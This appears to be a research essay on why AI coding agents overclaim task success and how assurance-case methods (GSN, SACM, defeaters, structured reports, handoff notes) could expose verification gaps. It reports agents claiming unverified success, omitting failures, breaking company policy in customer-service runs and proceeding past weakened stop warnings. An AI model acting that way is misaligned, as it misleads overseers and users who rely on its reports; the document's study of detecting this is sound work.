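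A model can apparently do well on one test of honest reporting and badly on another. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives Claude Fable 5 a dishonesty rate of 4.6% in summaries of code, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, or 75%.

Not every release improves on the last. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the model "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A company that deploys an agent could cause this failing with a badly written instruction, though it differs from an agent falsely claiming, unprompted, that it has finished a task.

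Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. In their own test, the three GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | Runs counted | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Real coding sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled reports from real sessions | Any false or unsupported claim | 37.24% |
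| Advani, tau2-bench | Failed runs | Closing message claims success | 35.6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Failed runs with a recorded status | Agent records "success" | 75.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Tasks with an unreadable file | No mention of the failure | 27.5–97.5%, by model |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews | False claim or omission | 80.4% |

Much of the spread in reported rates comes from differences in which runs the studies count. The studies with the highest rates count only runs in which the agent had something to disclose. Counting all runs lowers the OverclaimBench figure from 80.4% to 54.6%. The tau2-bench figure falls further, from 35.6% to 6.2%, because agents succeeded at most of its tasks.

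The threshold for counting a report as faulty matters just as much. Both studies drew on SWE-chat, but Yang and colleagues found a rate about twenty times Transluce's, partly because they included reports whose only fault was a wrong number.

The remaining differences come from the tasks. OverclaimBench's tasks are long and tedious, and Guo and colleagues made theirs impossible to complete. Real sessions include many small edits that an agent can easily finish and describe accurately.

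Someone reading a report does not know whether the agent finished, so they would probably find a different rate most useful: how often a report that mentions no problem is right. In OverclaimBench, 988 reports did not admit a gap, and only 366 of them (37%) came from runs that had touched every file. In tau2-bench, about 93% of claims of success were true, if we assume that every successful run ended with such a claim.

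The first premise therefore holds for long reviews and for tasks that agents often fail, where a report with no caveats is weak evidence that the work is complete. For short tasks that agents nearly always finish, a report with no caveats is usually right, and a longer one would be worth having only if it took very little effort to read.

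## How assurance cases mark what is unsupported

Engineers may leave a claim in an assurance case without evidence if they mark it. They use different marks depending on why the evidence is missing, because a test nobody has run yet calls for a different response from a fact the engineers chose to take on trust. If a task report labelled both "not verified", readers could not tell from the label which response was needed.

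### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to diagram an assurance case's argument. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains it and published the current edition, Version 3 of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, in 2021. The January 2026 revision of Bueno Momčilović's *OntoGSN* (2025), a machine-readable vocabulary for GSN, still cites Version 3 as its source.

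A GSN diagram has six main kinds of element:

| Element | What it holds | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | "Each invoice shows the customer's local date" |
| Strategy | How smaller claims add up to a larger one | "Argue separately about reading, converting and printing the time" |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The results of the 48 unit tests |
| Context | Information that defines terms or limits the claim's scope | "'Local' means the time zone of the billing address" |
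| Assumption | A statement that the author intentionally leaves without support | "The billing addresses are up to date" |
| Justification | Why the author chose a claim or strategy | "Tax rules require the local date" |

An assumption applies to the whole branch of the argument below it, but a justification applies to a single element. Arrows show what supports each goal, and no goal may support itself, either directly or through other goals.

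A small hollow diamond under a goal or strategy means the author has not developed it. In the invoice case, "The change works with a real database" would have one. A goal with neither support nor a diamond is an unmarked gap, and some GSN tools flag these automatically. However, the tools cannot assess the quality of the evidence. If the agent put its unit-test results directly under "Each invoice shows the customer's local date", the diagram would look complete. SCSC notes that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

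SCSC also says that if a search for more evidence fails, authors should rephrase the claim to fit the evidence they have, then work upwards and check whether each higher claim needs weakening too. The invoice agent would first change "All tests pass" to "The 48 unit tests pass". The higher claim "Each invoice shows the customer's local date" might then become "The code converts UTC times to the customer's local date", which at least shows the reader that the result depends on UTC.

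Authors can also build an argument from the evidence up. SCSC describes this method for projects that have test results but never planned an assurance case. An agent is in roughly that position when it stops work. The author writes down what each result shows, then combines these small claims into larger ones. SCSC warns against jumping too quickly to the top goal and recommends the method only to people experienced with GSN. An agent that reports "done" makes that kind of jump, so agents may need more help with combining results than with listing them.

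### The statuses a claim can carry

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) represents the same kind of argument in a form that software can process. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes software standards, publishes it. The approved version of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) is 2.3, from October 2023. OMG released a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026 for information only.

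In version 2.3, OMG gives every claim exactly one of six statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The default: the author puts the claim forward and should support it | "The edited code passes the unit tests" |
| needsSupport | The author has yet to provide the support | "The change works with a real database" |
| assumed | The author takes the claim as true without support | "The billing addresses are up to date" |
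| axiomatic | The author declares that the claim needs no argument | "UTC has no daylight saving time" |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned the claim | "All of the program's tests ran" |
| asCited | The claim takes its status from a claim elsewhere | A claim copied from a subagent's report |

The last status would help when agents delegate. If a subagent had only assumed a claim, the main agent's copy would also count as assumed, instead of becoming a plain assertion.

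Claims are "asserted" by default, so a claim that the author forgot about has the same status as a well-supported one. A safer default for agents would be to mark every claim as needing support until the agent attaches a record.

Authors can also give a status to the link between evidence and a claim. The invoice agent could assert that 48 unit tests passed, and mark the link between those tests and the claim that the invoice date is correct as needing support. Readers can then see that the doubt is about whether the tests show the date is correct, since nobody disputes that they passed.

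A claim may need more than one status. Suppose the agent assumes that the stored times are in UTC, and someone later finds that some are in New York time. Changing the claim's status from "assumed" to "defeated" would erase the record that the agent never checked it. According to a related entry in OMG's list of open issues, "defeated" and "asCited" are separate ideas that do not belong in the list of statuses. A draft annex, OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, cuts that list to asserted, assumed and axiomatic, and lets authors mark any claim separately as defeated or as needing development. The claim about UTC could then be marked both assumed and defeated, and someone tracing the error could see both facts.

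Both standards make the same main distinction. Another draft annex, OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, maps a GSN assumption to "assumed" and an undeveloped goal to one that needs development.

### Deficits and arguments for confidence

An assurance deficit is a known shortfall in an assurance case's evidence or reasoning. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give the example of a test oracle, the means by which engineers decide whether each test result is correct. The engineers validated their oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then, and the validation did not cover those changes. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value unless the engineers know more about the oracle and the changes.

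A verification gap can exist without anyone knowing about it. An agent that discloses the gap turns it into a deficit, which is by definition known, so someone can deal with it.

Many deficits concern the argument rather than the system. In SCSC's running example, the safety argument for an industrial press covers each known hazard, such as the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands, and cites an inspection report on the press's protective design. A critic might accept all of that and still ask why anyone should believe the list of hazards is complete or the inspectors were competent. Answering these questions inside the safety argument would make it hard to follow.

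GSN therefore allows a separate confidence argument. The author marks a link in the diagram, such as the one between a claim and its evidence or between a strategy and the hazard list it relies on. The marker refers to an argument for trusting that link. Each deficit then appears beside the step it weakens, and the safety argument stays short. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes a similar approach with a third strand for conformance. Some engineers put a number on confidence, but a confidence argument can be written entirely in words.

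For the invoice change, the main argument would be that the code reads the stored time, treats it as UTC, converts it and prints the date. The confidence argument would cover what the 48 tests exercised and which tests did not run. The report "Done. All tests pass." contains a conclusion and a reason for confidence, but no argument connecting them.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. Defeaters are central to eliminative argumentation, a method in which engineers build confidence by raising doubts and removing them one at a time. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds. Suppose the agent claims that each invoice shows the customer's local date and cites its 48 passing tests:

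- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, an invoice that should show 1 April shows 31 March.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The test program might count a test as passed even when it crashes.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound. If every sample time in the tests is in UTC, the tests would pass whatever the database holds.

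Usage varies. Bloomfield and Rushby, for instance, also call it undercutting when there is simply too little evidence.

The kind of defeater affects what to do next. If the test program is unreliable, the agent should fix it and rerun the same tests. If the sample times are all in UTC, rerunning the tests won't help, and the agent needs a different test. SCSC warns that people often challenge valid evidence when they should challenge what the author inferred from it. That warning applies to most of the cases from Yang and colleagues, where the agent's result was genuine.

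*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) collects defeaters from six safety arguments and sorts them into seven categories, including logical fallacies, operating conditions and invalid evidence. Six arguments are too few to show which doubts are most common. The wording of the paper's examples may be more useful to agents than the categories. In one example, a drone's battery charge is sufficient for the flight "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". An agent could similarly write "The dates are right unless the database holds local time", which is short and gives the reader one thing to check.

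Engineers often deal with defeaters implicitly, by questioning their own arguments as they write. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests doing this more deliberately by building a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. An agent building one for the invoice change would have to ask how code that passes its tests could still print the wrong date. One of the more obvious answers is a database in another time zone.

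Because the search for doubts has to stop somewhere, authors using eliminative argumentation can close a doubt as "Assumed OK" if its resolution is obvious. That is sensible for a possible fault in the programming language, but an agent could misuse the same label to close the doubt about UTC.

### The rule in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework is stricter than ordinary practice. In many assurance cases, smaller claims strongly suggest the claim above them but do not guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims to guarantee it wherever possible, and want engineers to acknowledge every step where they do not. While a case is still in development, engineers can fill such a step with a placeholder claim, "something missing here". The placeholder has no evidence, so it constantly reminds them that the step is incomplete.

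*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out an equally strict rule for exploratory defeaters, which are doubts that engineers raise to probe a case. If an investigation confirms the defeater, the claim it challenges becomes unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top claim. If the investigation neither confirms nor refutes the defeater, the challenged claim stays unsupported. According to a summary from SRI, Rushby's research institute, engineers must eventually refute an exploratory defeater, accept it as a residual risk, or change the system so that the doubt no longer applies.

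Suppose the claim "The task is complete" depends on "Each invoice shows the customer's local date", which depends on both "The code converts UTC to local time correctly" and "The stored times are in UTC". Someone points out that the stored times might be in New York time, and nobody resolves the doubt. The claim about the stored times is then unsupported, and so are the claims about the invoice date and the finished task. The claim about the conversion code keeps its support, because it does not depend on which time zone the stored times are in.

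Checking the database might refute the doubt. If the database holds New York time, the agent has to change the code. If the company releases the change without checking, the doubt becomes a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow residual doubts only if people know about them, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about them. When the agent reports only "Done. All tests pass.", the doubt does not meet these conditions because the company does not know about it.

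Whoever asked for the work should decide whether a doubt is acceptable. If the agent could decide this itself, it could mark any claim as supported again by declaring the risk tolerable.

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard concerns only credible doubts that would change the conclusion. Nearly every task leaves some doubt open, so without this limit nearly every report would end with "unsupported", and readers would soon ignore the word. The limit works much like the test for which gaps an agent should report.

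A more serious weakness is that the rule does not cover doubts that nobody raises, so an agent that looked for no defeaters would have a fully supported case. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) acknowledge a similar problem with human judgment, which is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Outside reviewers help, but they usually arrive late in a safety case's development.

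### Defeater Cards

After engineers settle a doubt, their reasons are easily lost. In *Defeater Cards* (June 2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues proposed a standard form for recording them. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and arranged them under six questions: what, who, when, where, why and how. A card records how someone found the doubt, which version and component it concerns, how serious it is, what the engineers did about it and what risk remains. It can also state what should prompt them to re-examine the doubt.

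The most relevant field for task reports is "why", which includes the reasons for raising or dismissing the doubt. Suppose the invoice agent did consider time zones but dismissed the doubt because a code comment reads "all times UTC". If the agent records that reason, a developer who knows the comment is years out of date can object. Otherwise, the developer sees the same report as if the agent had never considered time zones.

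Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in two case studies and left user studies for later, so there is no evidence yet that engineers would keep filling them in or that the cards improve decisions. A full card for every doubt would take up too much of a task report, but a single clause, such as "dismissed because of a comment in the code", would provide much of the benefit.

### Context, assumption or claim?

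The statement "stored times are in UTC" could go into an assurance case in at least three ways.

Recording "the database holds UTC" as context would limit the agent's claim to databases that hold UTC. "Each invoice shows the customer's local date" could then be true even if this company's invoices were wrong, because a database that didn't hold UTC would fall outside the claim. That is reasonable if the company specified UTC when it asked for the work. Otherwise, the agent has narrowed the task without telling anyone.

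An agent can report a statement it did not verify as an assumption, which means it takes the statement as true without support, or as a claim needing support, which means the work of supporting it is unfinished. The glossary of Adelard, which makes software for assurance cases, adds that an explicit assumption can indicate uncertainty or a matter that another party will settle.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group accepts a statement as axiomatic, without evidence, only if its truth is self-evident to practitioners in the field. A claim that times are stored in UTC should not count as axiomatic just because many developers regard this as good practice.

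The standards largely let the author decide whether a statement is an assumption or a claim that needs support. This is risky with agents, because an agent could skip a check, list a favorable result under "assumptions" and produce a report that looks careful.

Whether an agent marks an unverified statement as a claim or an assumption should depend on whether it could have checked it. If it could have, the statement is a claim that needs support, and the reader can send the agent back to finish the job. Otherwise, the statement is an assumption, and sending the agent back would not help because someone with access to the database has to check it.

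The invoice agent had no database in its test environment, so it could not inspect the stored times. It could have searched the repository for the code that writes them. If that code always stores UTC, the agent has evidence for its claim that the times are in UTC, although older or imported records might differ. If the agent never searched, the claim needs support. If it searched and found nothing, the claim is an assumption, and the agent should report where it looked and who could settle the question.

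"Could have checked" has to mean "could have checked with reasonable effort". An agent that can message its user could ask about almost anything, and few users would put up with that. But a question about the database's time zone is worth asking, because it takes seconds to answer and a wrong guess could misdate every invoice near midnight.

A reviewer can also use the agent's records to check whether the label "assumption" is right. It is probably wrong if the records show that the agent listed a folder containing the database settings file but never opened the file.

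## A task report that shows its gaps

Testing whether a fixed structure can expose gaps requires building one and trying it on a report with a hidden gap. As a starting point, Yang and colleagues want a completion claim to include the version, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim, and what remains unverified. For the agent whose plugin still hung, they suggest giving the 19-millisecond result with the mock client and then adding, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

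The supporting record would have helped most in the linter case. If the agent had put Biome's "Checked 236 files" line next to "All clean", a reader could have seen that the line did not show whether Biome had found errors.

All four items attach to claims, so they do not help when a report makes no claim about something the task required. In OverclaimBench, more than a quarter of the incomplete reviews had such an omission. The format therefore needs an entry for requirements, which the agent has to fill in by starting from the request and asking what supports each part of it. It also needs a separate entry for assumptions, because the item "what remains unverified" does not distinguish them from checks that nobody has run.

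### Huang's assurance ledger

In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) has already built a ledger that starts from requirements. Huang built it to combine the results of several methods for checking agents, since each method detects different failures.

An entry in the ledger has four parts: the system under assessment, a precise requirement, the situations in which it applies, and a standard of acceptance. The strictest standard is that the requirement holds in every possible run of the system. A weaker one is that, in a named collection of runs, the requirement applied a minimum number of times and no run violated it. Huang also allows a standard that limits the probability of a violation, at a stated level of confidence.

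Each requirement then has one of three statuses:

- Established: the evidence meets the standard.
- Addressed but not established: an available method could show that the requirement holds, but the evidence so far falls short.
- Unaddressed: no available method could show it.

If $R$ is the set of all requirements, $R^{\text{addr}}$ the ones that some method addresses and $R^{\text{est}}$ the established ones, there are two gaps:

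$$G_{\text{expr}} = R \setminus R^{\text{addr}}, \qquad G_{\text{est}} = R^{\text{addr}} \setminus R^{\text{est}}$$

$G_{\text{expr}}$ contains the unaddressed requirements. If the list of requirements is fixed, this set shrinks only when somebody adds a method that can address one of them. $G_{\text{est}}$ contains the requirements that are addressed but not established, and better evidence can shrink it.

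Every entry in $G_{\text{est}}$ has a reason, and Huang lists five. The invoice change could produce any of them:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Observed counterexample | A test invoice shows 31 March instead of 1 April |
| Insufficient applicability | Only one test invoice has a time near midnight |
| Absent evidence | The database tests exist, but nobody ran them |
| Unresolved assumption | The tests support the date only if stored times are in UTC |
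| Scope mismatch | The tests ran before the agent's last edit |

The reason usually suggests what to do next. A counterexample means the code needs fixing, while a scope mismatch may only require rerunning the same tests. Huang also distinguishes a method that nobody ran from one that ran and found nothing, because "no problems found" could describe both.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) has a similar table for reviewing research software, with columns for the claim, its evidence, a caveat and a status. One status is "scoped", for a claim that holds only within stated limits, such as a speed improvement that researchers measured on synthetic data. Many of an agent's claims would fit this status.

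### The test on 456 customer-service runs

Huang tried the ledger on runs from the telecom part of tau2-bench, the customer-service simulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, had attempted each of 114 tasks four times. Huang started with the benchmark's own scores and added three methods one at a time.

| Method | What it looks for | Runs flagged | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
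| Benchmark score | A wrong outcome | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | A breach of any of 19 company rules | 338 | 391 |
| Support check | A claim or sale that the agent's own readings do not support | 117 | 401 |
| Warning monitor | A run that resembles failed ones | 183 | 407 |

One run shows why the benchmark score was not enough. The agent looked up a suspended phone line, read that its contract had ended, and restored it anyway, against company policy. It then transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark gave the run full marks because it required only the transfer.

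The rule checker caught that run but missed another. In the other run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that plenty of data remained, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for $2. The agent broke no rules because it had checked the usage and the price as required. The support check flagged the sale because a top-up makes sense only if the data has run out.

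The support check is the most relevant to task reports. In 112 runs, the agent told the customer that the fault was fixed without having seen a healthy diagnostic result after its last change. Of the 181 claims of a fix in the whole set, 123 lacked this support. Many of these may still have been true, since 71 of the 117 runs that the check flagged had passed the benchmark. They are still verification gaps, and a benchmark that scores outcomes cannot detect them.

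The last six runs are weaker evidence of failure. Huang set the monitor to allow false alarms on up to 10% of the runs that the benchmark had passed. It flagged 22 of those 225 runs (9.8%), including these six, so all six may be false alarms. Some of the rule checker's flags are also a little unfair to the agent, because four rules depend on the type of fault, which the checker read from benchmark data that the agent never saw.

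No method flagged the other 49 runs, but this is not evidence that the agent followed company policy in them. Each method can detect only the kinds of problem it was designed to detect. An agent that misled a customer by choosing which true facts to mention could pass all four.

The finished ledger records these differences. Seven of the 20 rules in Huang's full list count as established for this set of runs, and the other 13 had at least one violation. One rule prohibits restoring a line whose contract has ended, and the agent broke it in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. Huang then considered a system with a gate, a program that refuses the prohibited call. If every call goes through the gate, the rule is established for that system, but it remains unmet for the original one. Rules that nobody listed appear as unaddressed.

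Even an established rule leaves some uncertainty. For example, the agent never made more than one tool call in a message. Attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other, so Huang treats the 114 tasks, rather than the 456 runs, as independent. If the agent would break the rule on a share $p$ of tasks, the chance of seeing no violation in 114 tasks is $(1-p)^{114}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

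$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/114} \approx 0.026$$

A perfect record is therefore still compatible with a violation rate of about 2.6%. Counting all 456 runs as independent would lower this upper limit to about 0.7%, which Huang calls optimistic. Both figures assume that future tasks come from the same mix as the tasks tested.

The limit also applies only to the rule as Huang worded it. The agent checked data usage before selling a top-up in all 181 runs where the rule required it, including the run where it sold a top-up to a customer with plenty of data left.

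Huang compiled this ledger afterwards from complete records, using simple stand-ins for some of the methods. No agent wrote one, and nobody used one to make a decision. The full ledger would be far too long for an ordinary task report, but the report could easily use the same statuses and reasons.

### The invoice report, rewritten

The invoice agent's original report was "Done. All tests pass." Suppose that before writing the new report, the agent searches the repository for the code that writes the stored times and finds none. It also rereads the request, which covers each invoice, and notices that some customers have no billing address. Its report could then be:

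> **Changed:** The code now converts UTC times to the customer's local date, using the time zone of the billing address (commit 7c41e0b, three files).<br>
> **Checked:** All 48 unit tests pass on that commit. Every sample time in them is in UTC. The output is in unit-tests.log.<br>
> **Not checked:** The database tests did not run because this environment has no database. They need to be run before merging.<br>
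> **Assumed:** The database holds UTC. If it holds New York time, some invoices will show the wrong day. I found no code in this repository that writes those times, so someone with database access has to confirm the time zone.<br>
> **Undecided:** The request does not specify what to show for customers with no billing address. Their invoices show the UTC date.

This is about 120 words and takes around half a minute to read. It gives the statuses without using Huang's terms. The conversion code works on the 48 tests. The requirement that each invoice show the local date is addressed but not established, because the database tests did not run and the UTC assumption is unresolved. The requirement is unaddressed for customers with no billing address, because no test can pass or fail until somebody decides which date is right.

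The entry for each gap also includes what to do about it. A developer could run the database tests, ask a colleague about the time zone and choose a date for customers without an address, all without reading the code.

Writing the report may also improve the work, because an agent that has to fill in "Assumed" properly has a reason to look for the code that writes the stored times.

Agents could also be too cautious. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, although the button on one chart did not have it. The right correction is to keep the claim for the other places and report that this button has no tooltip. Withdrawing the whole claim would avoid the error but hide work the agent had done.

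There is some indirect evidence on whether agents would fill in such a form. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave agents coding tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as source files they had no permission to change. When an obstacle needed outside help, 34.0% of runs continued until they used up their 80 steps. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person cut this to 6.7%. The tool's instructions made it acceptable not to finish, so the improvement did not come from the form alone. One model also rarely used the tool.

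Calling the tool created a ticket with fields for the obstacle, the agent's attempts to get around it, the evidence, why outside help was necessary, what help the agent wanted and when work could resume. Agents almost always named the obstacle and the help they needed, but in 35.7% of tickets they only partly described their progress and what they had verified. None of these fields directly covers either. Chen and colleagues did not test whether adding such a field would help, but the pattern suggests that agents mostly report what a form has fields for.

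The choice of entries matters because a form without "Not checked" and "Assumed" could make omissions more likely, as strict output formats did in tests by Guo and colleagues.

No study has tested this format on readers. Yang and colleagues call their own version a design proposal and say its effect on people's decisions is unknown.

### When another agent takes over

A developer who receives the invoice report can ask a colleague about the database or remember that the company moved its servers last year. An agent that takes over the work has only the information it receives or can look up. It can also read more than a busy person would, and it may act on the report within seconds.

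In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much a written handover helps. They interrupted agents at 181 points in 75 coding tasks and had another agent continue each time. The new agent received the partly edited files, either alone or with the full log, a prose summary, or notes under fixed headings. Compared with the files alone, the summaries and the notes reduced the median number of steps by 20% to 46%, depending on the model. The effect on whether agents solved the task was smaller and less consistent.

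However, the fixed headings did not clearly improve on prose. For each of the three models that took over, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 1.2 percentage points between the two formats, and prose usually saved slightly more steps. In one task, agents succeeded with the prose summary and with the full log but failed with the structured notes, which left unclear whether the earlier tests had passed. In another, only the agent with structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix.

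In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) found a result more favorable to structured notes. On 739 synthetic tasks, GPT-5.4 met every criterion 52.1% of the time with structured notes and 42.8% with a prose summary of the same length. The comparison was slightly biased toward the notes, because the length limit cut off some summaries and some of the notes were written with knowledge of the required output fields. On the 429 tasks without these problems, the average score was about 3 points out of 100 higher with the notes. Many of the criteria concerned how accurately the model reported the state of the work, while KC and Budathoki scored whether the final code passed its tests. Structured notes may therefore improve the accuracy of reports more than the quality of the repair.

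The evidence for the second premise is fairly modest. Agents benefit from a written handover, but headings do not guarantee that it will include the important facts. It would be sensible to allow a free-text line at the end for anything that does not fit under the headings.

For another agent, the invoice report would need several changes:

| Item | For a person | For another agent |
|---|---|---|
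| Version | The commit | The commit, with an instruction to confirm that the files still match it |
| Tests that passed | The result and its main limit | The exact command, the environment and the output file |
| Tests that did not run | "Run them before merging" | A pending task, with the command and what it needs |
| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false | A condition that stops certain actions until somebody settles it |
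| Failed attempts | Usually nothing | What the agent tried and what happened |

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) shows why confirming the version matters. It describes a system for messages between agents in which each claim comes with records from a log that the sending agent cannot alter. A program classes each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and the sender's own word never counts as proof. In a trial with 712 false claims, the system accepted ten, all of which relied on outdated evidence: a set of tests had passed, then failed after the code changed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. The records were genuine, so the receiving agent could have avoided the mistake only by checking whether they still applied. Jarmak recommends tying each test result to the environment and to the versions of the work and the checker, which would make that check possible.

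Assumptions need the biggest change, because a warning can be included in a handover and still have no effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated office tasks in which one agent had correctly found a reason not to proceed. In one case, a document needed security approval before anyone could send it outside the company. The handover message mentioned the approval but called it a formality, so the next agent acknowledged that it was missing and asked for the document to be sent anyway.

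Sun and colleagues took 64 handover messages, most of which had weakened the warning, and gave each to two agents. The agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The researchers then restored four things: an explicit label that work must stop, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell to zero. Leaving out only the stop label raised the rate to 7.0%, but it stayed at zero when any one of the other three was missing. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because the receiving agents' rules made explicit blockers binding and caveats optional.

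For the invoice change, the entry about UTC could become:

> Stop: Do not merge this change until someone with database access confirms that stored times are in UTC. Ask the billing team. Meanwhile, leave the pull request open and work on the case where a customer has no billing address.

The receiving agent should also check the report. KC and Budathoki told agents that the notes were historical and "not ground truth", and asked them to verify important claims against the files. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* warns that without such checks, an agent that reads about a new safeguard may skip its own precautions, and the error then spreads to every agent that trusts the announcement. The paper argues for this risk but does not measure it.

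Repeating completed work seems to be less of a problem. Li and colleagues looked at 114 continuations in which structured notes recorded that an address update had already happened, and agents repeated the update in two of them.

If the first agent does not know something, its notes should mark it as unknown. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) recommends this for automated coding research, where each worker starts from the previous one's record. If the invoice agent wrote only "times are in UTC", the next agent might copy this into its own report, and after two or three handovers nobody would know that it began as a guess.

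### Where the comparison with assurance cases is weak

Engineers may work on an assurance case for years, and people may rely on it for as long as the system is in use, while the invoice change might take an agent ten minutes. Much of an assurance case's value comes from the time people spend looking for doubts and challenging each other's answers, and a form with the right headings does not replace that work. The invoice agent could fill in every entry and still not think of the database's time zone.

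An agent can write a long report with little effort, so the main limit on the report's length is the reader's attention. The structured notes in KC and Budathoki's study added roughly 2,800 characters to the next agent's first prompt, compared with about 80,000 for the full log. Another agent can easily read 2,800 characters, but a person who receives 20 such reports a day probably won't read them all. Larger tasks could justify something closer to a real assurance case. Anthropic, for example, describes coding sessions that lasted several hours, with separate agents to plan, build and evaluate an application.

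A harder problem is that the agent writes the report on its own work. Companies also write their own safety cases and have an interest in the result, but a safety case is mainly about equipment, which other people can inspect. A task report is largely about what the agent did, and an agent that skipped a check also decides whether to mention it.

Part of the solution is to have a program write as much of the report as possible. KC and Budathoki had a program use the records to fill in the changed files, the latest test command and its result, while the agent described its progress and remaining uncertainty. For the invoice change, a program could report the commit, the changed files and the result of the 48 tests. It could also compare the tests in the repository with those in the log and find that the database tests never ran.

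A program would have much more trouble finding the UTC assumption, so reporting it depends on the agent's judgment and honesty. A separate agent, like the evaluator in Anthropic's system, could read the change and list the assumptions behind it. That agent would have no skipped work of its own to hide, but it might miss the same things as the first agent.

Requirements are difficult for a different reason. Huang extracted 20 rules from a written company policy, and a human reviewer still had to repair two of them. But the invoice request was only one sentence long. An agent that writes its own list of requirements could leave out the difficult ones and then report that it had met them all.

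Building the list from the user's own words is safer. The phrase "each invoice" leads the agent to consider customers with no billing address. But a list built this way will miss requirements the user never stated. For example, the company may need reprinted invoices to keep their original dates, which the new code would also change. A careful agent or reader might notice this, but the format does not ensure it.

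Finally, most tasks would do little harm if they went wrong. If an agent puts the wrong label on a button, somebody will notice and fix it in a minute, and a five-part report would take longer than the fix. But the size of a task doesn't reliably show how much harm it could do. The invoice change touched only three files, and it could have moved revenue into the wrong quarter.

### When one sentence is enough

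An agent can report in one sentence if its checks confirmed that the final version meets the whole request, it made no assumption that could realistically be wrong in a way that would change what the reader does next, and the reader could easily undo the change. For a small change, the whole report might be "Renamed getDate to getLocalDate in six files; the full test suite passes on commit 91d2f3a."

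The report should have a line for each gap. Its length then depends on the number of gaps rather than the amount of work, so two days of thoroughly tested changes might need a shorter report than the invoice task did.

Agents should be required to use the full format for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data, sending payments or releasing software to customers, even if they found no gaps. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend matching the depth of checking to the decision that depends on the report. A reader who wrongly believes that a merged change includes a fix, for example, may release software without it.

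An agent that wants to hide a gap can exploit this rule by deciding that one sentence is enough, so a program that reads the records should make part of the decision. It could require the full format whenever some of the repository's tests did not run, a file changed after the last test, or the agent used a command that deletes or deploys something. The invoice task would have met the condition about tests, so the agent would have had to write the full report, including the entry for assumptions.

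## Weighing the evidence behind a claim

The rewritten invoice report lists 48 passing unit tests under "Checked", and readers must work out how much those tests prove. The third premise is that a reader or a program can do this, for example by calculating the probability that a claim is true or by sorting the evidence into a few grades. The calculations explain why some checks count for more than others, but there is little evidence that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

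### What a passing check is worth

A passing check supports a claim only to the extent that the check would have failed if the claim were false. The health check behind "deployed and healthy" would have passed even if that claim were false, so it doesn't support the claim.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. If $C$ is the claim and $E$ is the result of the check, the ratio is

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

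The ratio's numerator is the probability of seeing the result if the claim is true, and its denominator is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the result should not change anyone's mind. Multiplying the odds from the starting belief (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) by the ratio gives the updated odds, which can then be converted back to a probability.

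Suppose a developer initially puts the probability that the invoice change is right at 0.7, or odds of about 2.33 to 1. If the change is right, the unit tests pass with probability 0.99. If it is wrong, they still pass with probability 0.6, because many faults would not affect them. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99 / 0.6 = 1.65, which raises them to about 3.85 to 1 and the probability to about 0.79.

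An end-to-end test would print an invoice from a real database record and compare its date with one worked out by hand. If the test passes with probability 0.95 when the change is right and 0.05 when it is wrong, the ratio is 19. A pass then raises the belief that the change is right from 0.7 to about 0.98.

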